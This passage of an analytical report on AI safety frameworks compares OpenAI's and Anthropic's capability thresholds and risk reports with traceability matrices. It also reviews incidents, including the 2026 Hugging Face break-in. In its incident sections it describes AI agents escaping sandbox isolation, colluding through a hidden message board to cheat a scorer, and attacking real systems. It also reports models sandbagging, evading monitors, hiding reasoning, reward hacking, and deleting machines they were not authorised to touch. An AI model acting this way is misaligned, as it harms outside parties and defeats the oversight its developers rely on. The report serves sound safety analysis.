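The matrix's clearest advantage is speed, because a program can check for empty rows each time a developer changes the model. The DeepMind review took three months and appeared nearly a year after the safety case. DeepMind had expected that case to hold only for immediate successors within four months. METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report was faster, but by then the model had been in public use for weeks.

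## Safety frameworks that tie release decisions to capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies use safety frameworks, which are policies they write themselves, to decide what to release. A framework lists dangerous abilities and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. Tests under a framework cover only the listed abilities, so it matters how the company chooses them.

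### From a risk to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of threshold gating. It covers categories of risk that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each category, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

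OpenAI's capability thresholds are written descriptions, which can't be run as tests, so OpenAI links each one to tests that stand in for it. Most of these tests have an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. OpenAI also links each threshold to safeguards, which a model rated High needs before release and a model rated Critical needs during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

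If L is the list of thresholds, the rule is roughly:

release the model if, for every threshold in L, the model is below it or the safeguards for it are sufficient.

Under this rule, a danger outside L cannot delay a release, however serious it is. The company could still choose to delay for another reason.

### OpenAI's framework as a table

The table puts the framework's thresholds next to the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026.

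| Threshold | OpenAI's tests for Astra | Rating | Safeguards the framework requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry, High: help a novice create a known threat | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting | Reached, as a precaution | Security controls; protection against misuse before release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical: help an expert create a new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | Four tests of biological design | Not reached | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
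| Cybersecurity, High: automate attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of practical flaws | Retired as too easy for current models | Reached | As for biology, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical: as described above | Six automated benchmarks, expert trials, outside tests | Reached | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
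| AI self-improvement, High: as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Five tests of research and engineering | Not reached | Security controls |
| AI self-improvement, Critical: fully automated AI research | The same five tests | Not reached | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |

This looks much like a traceability matrix. A reader can start from a threshold and find its tests and safeguards, and an empty cell would show that one was missing. The framework calls for a second such table, in which OpenAI lists the ways a particular release could cause severe harm and maps each one to safeguards.

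The main difference is that a row in the invented car's matrix passes when the car passes its tests, whereas OpenAI treats test scores as one input to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research or disregard a score because the test was poor, so a reader could not work out the ratings from the scores alone.

The High row for biology shows why some judgement is necessary. Astra refused many of the questions, and a model can refuse questions it could have answered, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

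| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's unadjusted scores exceed two of the four thresholds, and its adjusted scores exceed three. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

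The four tests in the Critical row for biology are all about design, such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on each, so OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards. But the Critical threshold also covers a model that completes the whole process through laboratory equipment without a person, and none of the four tests covers this. SecureBio, an outside tester, gave Astra some longer biology tasks to do by itself, but OpenAI's stated conclusion rests on the four design tests. A matrix would show this row as covered because it has tests, even though they address only part of the threshold.

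The links in the self-improvement rows are loose too. The High threshold concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with what they had in 2024. One of its tests measures how many of 41 real bugs from the company's experiments the model can fix. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days. Astra fixed 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI put below its indicative threshold. It's hard to tell how much a model speeds up a research team from the number of bugs it fixes.

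### How a danger gets a row

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, the harm must be severe, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and AI must make possible something that existing tools could not. The danger must also be "measurable", meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

This last criterion reverses the order of work in the aviation standard DO-178C, where engineers write a requirement and then look for a test. If they can't find one, the empty row stays in the matrix as a reminder. At OpenAI, a danger without a good test never becomes a row, so every tracked category will have tests.

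The untestable dangers don't disappear. OpenAI puts some of them on a separate list of Research Categories, which had five entries in April 2025:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- deliberately doing badly on tests (sandbagging)
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

The company promises to study the Research Categories and develop tests for them, but they have no thresholds, so only three of the eight dangers on the two lists can trigger the release gate directly. There is a practical reason to omit the thresholds, since one that nobody can measure would block either every release or none. Under the framework, the Research Categories can still influence release decisions indirectly. For example, if a model can sandbag, testers should find a way around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit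 for the model's abilities.

The release of Astra is an example. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in the reasoning it writes out before answering, which OpenAI's monitors read. When the UK AI Security Institute told Astra to follow constraints on how it wrote this reasoning, it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI disclosed these results and said it was still investigating, but there was no threshold for this behavior. This gap is more serious than most because a model that can hide its abilities makes the evidence for every other row less reliable.

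The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a Critical threshold for persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI decided that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm, removed it from the framework, and left it to other policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, objects that society could not cope with a model that reached the Critical threshold, and that a company should be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems".

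A version of this row has since returned because of new legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets them, covers "harmful manipulation" along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The other three categories have a table of risk tiers, but harmful manipulation has only a short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Monitoring may well be the better method for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time, but relying on it also means that concerns about manipulation are unlikely to delay a release.

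Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets its thresholds, called critical capability levels, by identifying "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow each one. This method can include dangers for which no test exists, but it misses any that nobody foresaw.

### Margins before a threshold

A model in training can cross a threshold between two rounds of tests, so companies want a warning before it does. DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests, each with an alert level meant to be low enough to trigger before the model reaches the critical level.

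Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set a margin of six times the effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Suppose a model passes its tests at an effective compute of 1. With a sixfold margin, a model should not reach the threshold until about 6, so if the company tests again at 4, it should still be in time.

It is hard to know whether the margin exists. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed number with informal estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

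They don't always improve smoothly from one model to the next. In a new OpenAI test of breaking through the kind of software used to contain AI agents, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. An alert level of five would have given no warning before Astra. (Tests during training might have, if the company ran them often enough.)

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened security, paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

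On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. It described a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The two-week pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, so not all of these measures were a response to Astra's test results.

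On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical, and this time gave evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. The system card describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

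The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

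An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the system card describes two such successes in detail. OpenAI had to decide whether these were enough to count as "many" and how much weight to give Irregular's result, and it chose the more cautious answer. A fixed rule based on Irregular's tests alone might have rated Astra below Critical, so judgement led to a stricter decision in this case. But the framework also allows a company to use its judgement to give a lower rating, including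 when it may be under more pressure to release.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and 27 days after the first announcement. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. In another test, it gave the models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

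It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. Under the framework, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. This complied with the rule if the stricter controls counted as meeting that standard, but the 2025 framework does not define the standard, so outsiders can't check.

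OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but the company gave no date. The April 2025 version still appears to be current in early December 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI did publish *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal use and public release.

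### Why Anthropic moved to risk reports

Anthropic's early policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a threshold, the company would apply specified safeguards, or pause if it could not. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

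Ambiguous thresholds were another problem. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it also published the sabotage report that METR reviewed. In the new policy, Anthropic accepts that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

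The threshold for automated research shows how hard thresholds are to write. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a doubled year's would be equivalent to multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81.

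Version 3.4 clarifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it by the same amount, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing most of the work of improving AI while the model stays below this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

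The policy still lists thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it mostly requires Anthropic to respond to them with an argument. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. The report must explain how the company chose which dangers to assess, what evidence it has, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. A new public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed needs its own analysis at release.

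The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the report is adequate and what to do next. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the argument relies heavily on other companies posing similar risks. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it.

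Some if-then commitments remain, but their conditions now concern competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. In other cases it may pause but has not promised to.

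For critics who want binding commitments, this is a clear loss, because the old policy gave outsiders a promise to hold Anthropic to, even if the company might have broken it under pressure. Anthropic had already weakened the promise before 2026. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) points out that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

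OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, notes that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

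Anthropic's change makes it easier to address unlisted failures. A risk report can cover a newly noticed danger, whereas a list of thresholds can't include it until the company revises its policy. Anthropic made a similar point in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they "may miss emerging risks". But including a danger in a risk report doesn't automatically trigger a response, so someone at the company has to find it worrying enough to act.

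### MIRI's critique and the current texts

In early 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five companies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a good plan would avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. They found that the frameworks made some attempt to avoid detectable dangers and a few helped improve detection, but allowance for undetected dangers was largely absent.

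One paper shows the problem by inserting missing words into the companies' own sentences. DeepMind's protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm" become protections for models that "we assess to" pose such risks. A model whose danger the tests missed would therefore get no extra protection.

Collman and colleagues mainly demand an estimate of total risk. Suppose a company reduces each of three listed dangers to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, while everything left off the list carries a 1% chance. The total is about 1.3%, and more than three quarters of it comes from outside the list. Further work on the listed dangers could not bring the total below 1%. A real company would have great difficulty estimating the risk from unlisted dangers. The Good-Turing method described earlier needs a log of past failures, and there is no log of AI catastrophes. Collman and colleagues reply that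 even a guess is better than leaving the number out, because other people can then criticise it.

Some of the criticism no longer applies because the frameworks have since changed. Collman and colleagues criticized companies for treating test results as the limit of what a model could do, based on OpenAI's 2023 version. OpenAI now describes any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Collman and colleagues also wanted probabilities. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although its compliance framework contains no such figures. Anthropic now requires an overall assessment of risk in each report, but does not require a number.

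The documents arguably deal with unlisted dangers less well than they used to. OpenAI (2023) included a process for identifying unknown risks. The closest equivalent in the 2025 version is a periodic review of the categories, and the document does not describe how anyone would search for new ones. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 required "a compelling case" that no danger it had failed to evaluate posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues thought the policy failed this standard because it left out highly persuasive models on the grounds that nobody understood them well enough. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic give its criteria for choosing which dangers to include. This requirement is easier to satisfy honestly, but it removes a claim of completeness that a reviewer could have tried to disprove.

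The critique underestimates safeguards that don't depend on the list. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised actions of any kind and can stop a task while it is running, so they might catch an agent doing something harmful that no threshold describes. Isolating models from the internet during training also helps guard against harms that the thresholds miss. These safeguards do less against a person who gets harmful help through ordinary-looking requests, since the model is then doing what the user asked. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also sometimes evade such monitors when told to.

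### Legal duties to identify risks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The risk must also come from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without searching for other causes. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law.

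Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

OpenAI describes a process for identifying dangers that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. The process produced the same four categories that the Code already names. An outsider can't tell whether there was anything else to add, because the document doesn't list the other dangers the company considered or explain why it left them out.

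## Incidents compared with the tests that preceded them

When a system fails after passing its tests, investigators can go back and look for the test that should have caught the fault. They may find one or more of four kinds of gap, which the invented brake from earlier can illustrate:

- No requirement: nobody wrote that the car must brake for people in reflective clothing.
- A requirement without a test: somebody wrote it down, but nobody tried it.
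- A test with the wrong pass criterion: the tester recorded that the car braked, but not that it swerved into the next lane.
- A false assumption about the surroundings: the team thought its test track was closed, but people were walking on it.

Of these, only a requirement without a test leaves an empty row in the matrix.

### Uber and the pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, but she was not at a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

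The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation. The software kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path, because Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after the sensors detected her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car could do little by then, because Uber had not designed its braking system to avoid an imminent collision.

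This is a clear case of a missing requirement. A team could have tested such a car on every kind of pedestrian at every kind of crossing, and its matrix would have shown full coverage. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew the scene when it made this estimate, but the estimate suggests that the requirement could be met once someone had written it.

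The NTSB gave a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road. She was looking at a video on a mobile device. Uber's system relied on an attentive operator to step in, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The attentive operator was therefore an assumption about the system's surroundings, and it was false that night. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, so it may have been nobody's job to question the assumption or the list of pedestrians.

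### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. AI researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In a longer account, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had generally looked good before the release. An A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions, had also generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made a release test for it.

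OpenAI's Model Spec already had a clause against sycophancy. A table matching each clause to its release tests would have shown no test for this one, so ordinary traceability might have prevented this incident. OpenAI has since published such a table, the Model Spec Evals described earlier.

The A/B test had the wrong pass criterion. It measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery, so sycophancy could have raised the score. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It believes that its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Training and testing were therefore both biased towards whatever pleased users, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the effects of that training.

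The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. Those impressions are hard to weigh without knowing how often testers have similar doubts about harmless updates. But the testers were the only part of the process that could notice a problem nobody had chosen to measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

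In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Safety depended on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the open internet. They escaped this isolation on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

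Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

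OpenAI had evidence that its assumption about isolation was wrong well before July:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The published account describes no shutdown |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
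| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |

The agents were back on the internet the day after the tests restarted. The requirement that they stay isolated had in effect already failed in use, but OpenAI had no process for recording these observations as a failed row in a traceability matrix and blocking further tests. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board and that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

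The benchmark also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The correlation doesn't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones. Agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more chances to find the board. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It did not write a test for how readily a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym until after the incident.

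Training had made the behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the grader rewarded the copy as a correct answer. A test with the wrong pass criterion usually only misses a fault, but using that test for training can also train the fault into the model. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident.

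The two investigations differ on why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI describes them mainly as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a general way to produce the flags within about four hours, but thought the scorer might fail them for cheating. Greenblatt says they were mistaken, although OpenAI elsewhere describes ExploitGym as including a judge that checks for shortcuts. If the missing requirement had only called for hiding the answers better, it would have helped with agents looking for answers. It would not have addressed the many agents that already had an answer and were trying to make it look honest.

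Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, accounted for roughly 5%. A matrix that covered only release decisions would have left out the main model involved. OpenAI now says it will run alignment evaluations on internal models too. The incident also contributed to the pause in training described in the previous section.

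### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, the outside company that later tested Astra. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Checking the connection before the tests began would have exposed the mistake, so the isolation can be seen as an untested requirement on the test environment. The instructions also did not state which systems were off limits.

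The models behaved differently once they reached real systems:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't. It tried to stop seven more times.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise.
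- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that nothing was real, and the newest of the three stopped when it realised otherwise, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging.

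Anthropic changed its explanation after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the internal model at the point where it had backed away, and it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now describes two alignment faults, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. It also regrets using what the models wrote to make "such strong claims" about what they believed.

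Failed isolation and the models' behaviour can both explain the incidents. Anthropic still thinks that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but isolation wouldn't have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

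Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models but had not tested for them under the relevant conditions. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

### A small drop that counted as noise

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 showed a faint warning sign before its release. The company trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

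The pass criterion was roughly that the new version should not be clearly worse than the old one. The safety of this rule depends on how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose one version misbehaves in 5% of runs and another in 10%, and a developer tests each 60 times. A standard significance test would miss the difference more than 80% of the time. When a test finds no significant decline, it may therefore have been too small to detect a real one.

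Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training, adding more exercises of this kind. The resulting model scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports Anthropic's view that the exercises help, but it does not show that they would have prevented the incident.

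Anthropic has also turned the incidents into tests. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't predict behaviour in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way. The exercise is useful for comparing models, but it does not quite test the situation that led to the incidents.

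### Where the gaps fell

The table sorts these incidents by the gaps that contributed to them. It groups Anthropic's four incidents together, although the small drop in test scores applies only to Mythos 5.

| Incident | No requirement | Requirement without a test | Wrong pass criterion | False assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber | Expect people to cross anywhere | | | The operator is watching the road |
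| GPT-4o | | Do not flatter | Users like the new version | |
| Hugging Face | | Stay within bounds when a task is impossible | Training rewarded copied answers | Agents cannot reach the internet |
| Anthropic | | Stay within bounds when the evidence is mixed | A small drop is noise | The exercise has no internet access |

Only Uber's row has an entry under "no requirement". This partly depends on how broadly one reads a requirement. "Stay within bounds" applies to almost any misconduct by an agent, and a developer could link it to a few easy tests and report it as covered. If a requirement has to name the situation, such as an impossible task, the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents had no requirement either.

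False assumptions appear in three of the four rows. Engineers could put many of these into a matrix by writing each one as a requirement, such as "no test machine can reach the internet", and linking it to a check, but they would first need to notice the assumption. A single check may also not be enough, since OpenAI's agents found a new way out within days of the repair.

### Faults that tests caught before release

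Listed tests do catch serious problems. The clearest recent example is Astra, whose cyber tests slowed its development (see the previous section). OpenAI announced its concern about Astra less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether the same evidence would have made the company equally cautious in June. OpenAI had also already listed cyber risk as a danger, with its own threshold and tests.

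OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a more mixed example. Before release, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol continue from points partway through records of employees' work with coding agents, and another model checked for misconduct. Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside the company showed a similar increase. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

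The test detected a real change before customers had the model. OpenAI judged that the absolute rates were low, advised users to supervise long tasks, and released Sol. It suspected that the change was partly due to the model's greater persistence, which it later named as a cause of the Hugging Face incident too. A listed test had therefore detected a related tendency in one of the two models involved. This doesn't mean that the test predicted the break-in, since the internal model did most of the damage and the test covered ordinary coding work.

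The system card also shows how sensitive a test can be once someone has named the fault. Using past ChatGPT conversations in the same way, OpenAI estimated that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, an increase of two in 10,000. It judged this acceptable as well. OpenAI compared many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be noise.

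OpenAI also reported in the card, dated 9 July, that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Within days, at least one Sol agent had run code on a Hugging Face production server. This does not contradict the card, because the agent was repeating an attack that the other model had already carried out. But it shows that a limit found when testing a model alone may not hold when the model can use another model's discoveries.

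### Rates and hindsight

These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show how often full coverage misleads. A comparable list of systems that passed their tests and then worked well would be far longer. Faults that developers find and fix before release also attract less attention, and many probably never appear in a system card.

The rate of harmful runs depends on the denominator, even when a developer publishes one. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding a seventh, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which would make the rate about one in 69 million. In the simulated exercise designed to resemble the incidents, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. These figures measure different things, and none gives the chance that a model will attack an outside system when an exercise is impossible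 and the connection is open.

The published record of incidents is also incomplete. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log would at least let people count how many incidents fell under each kind of gap.

Hindsight makes some missing rows look more obvious than they were. Uber has little excuse for its missing row, because people cross roads outside crossings every day. A cyber exercise with an accidental internet connection, contradictory clues and no permitted solution is much harder to anticipate. But in several of these cases, developers had evidence of problems before the worst events occurred. GPT-4o's testers had doubts, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in May. Anthropic had the January incident in its records for months while it continued to use exercises from the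 same partner.

The investigations also differ in independence and scope. The NTSB, a government agency, was independent of Uber. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood mainly to events between 7 and 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation. The evidence about earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. Anthropic also wrote its own account, although it has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

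## Trials of methods that look for unlisted failures

In several of the incidents above, the developers found the gap in their tests only after something had gone wrong. Engineers can try to find such gaps earlier by mapping who controls a system, watching it closely in use, or having people and AI agents search a finished model for faults. These methods find problems that a list left out, but it is much harder to tell how much they miss.

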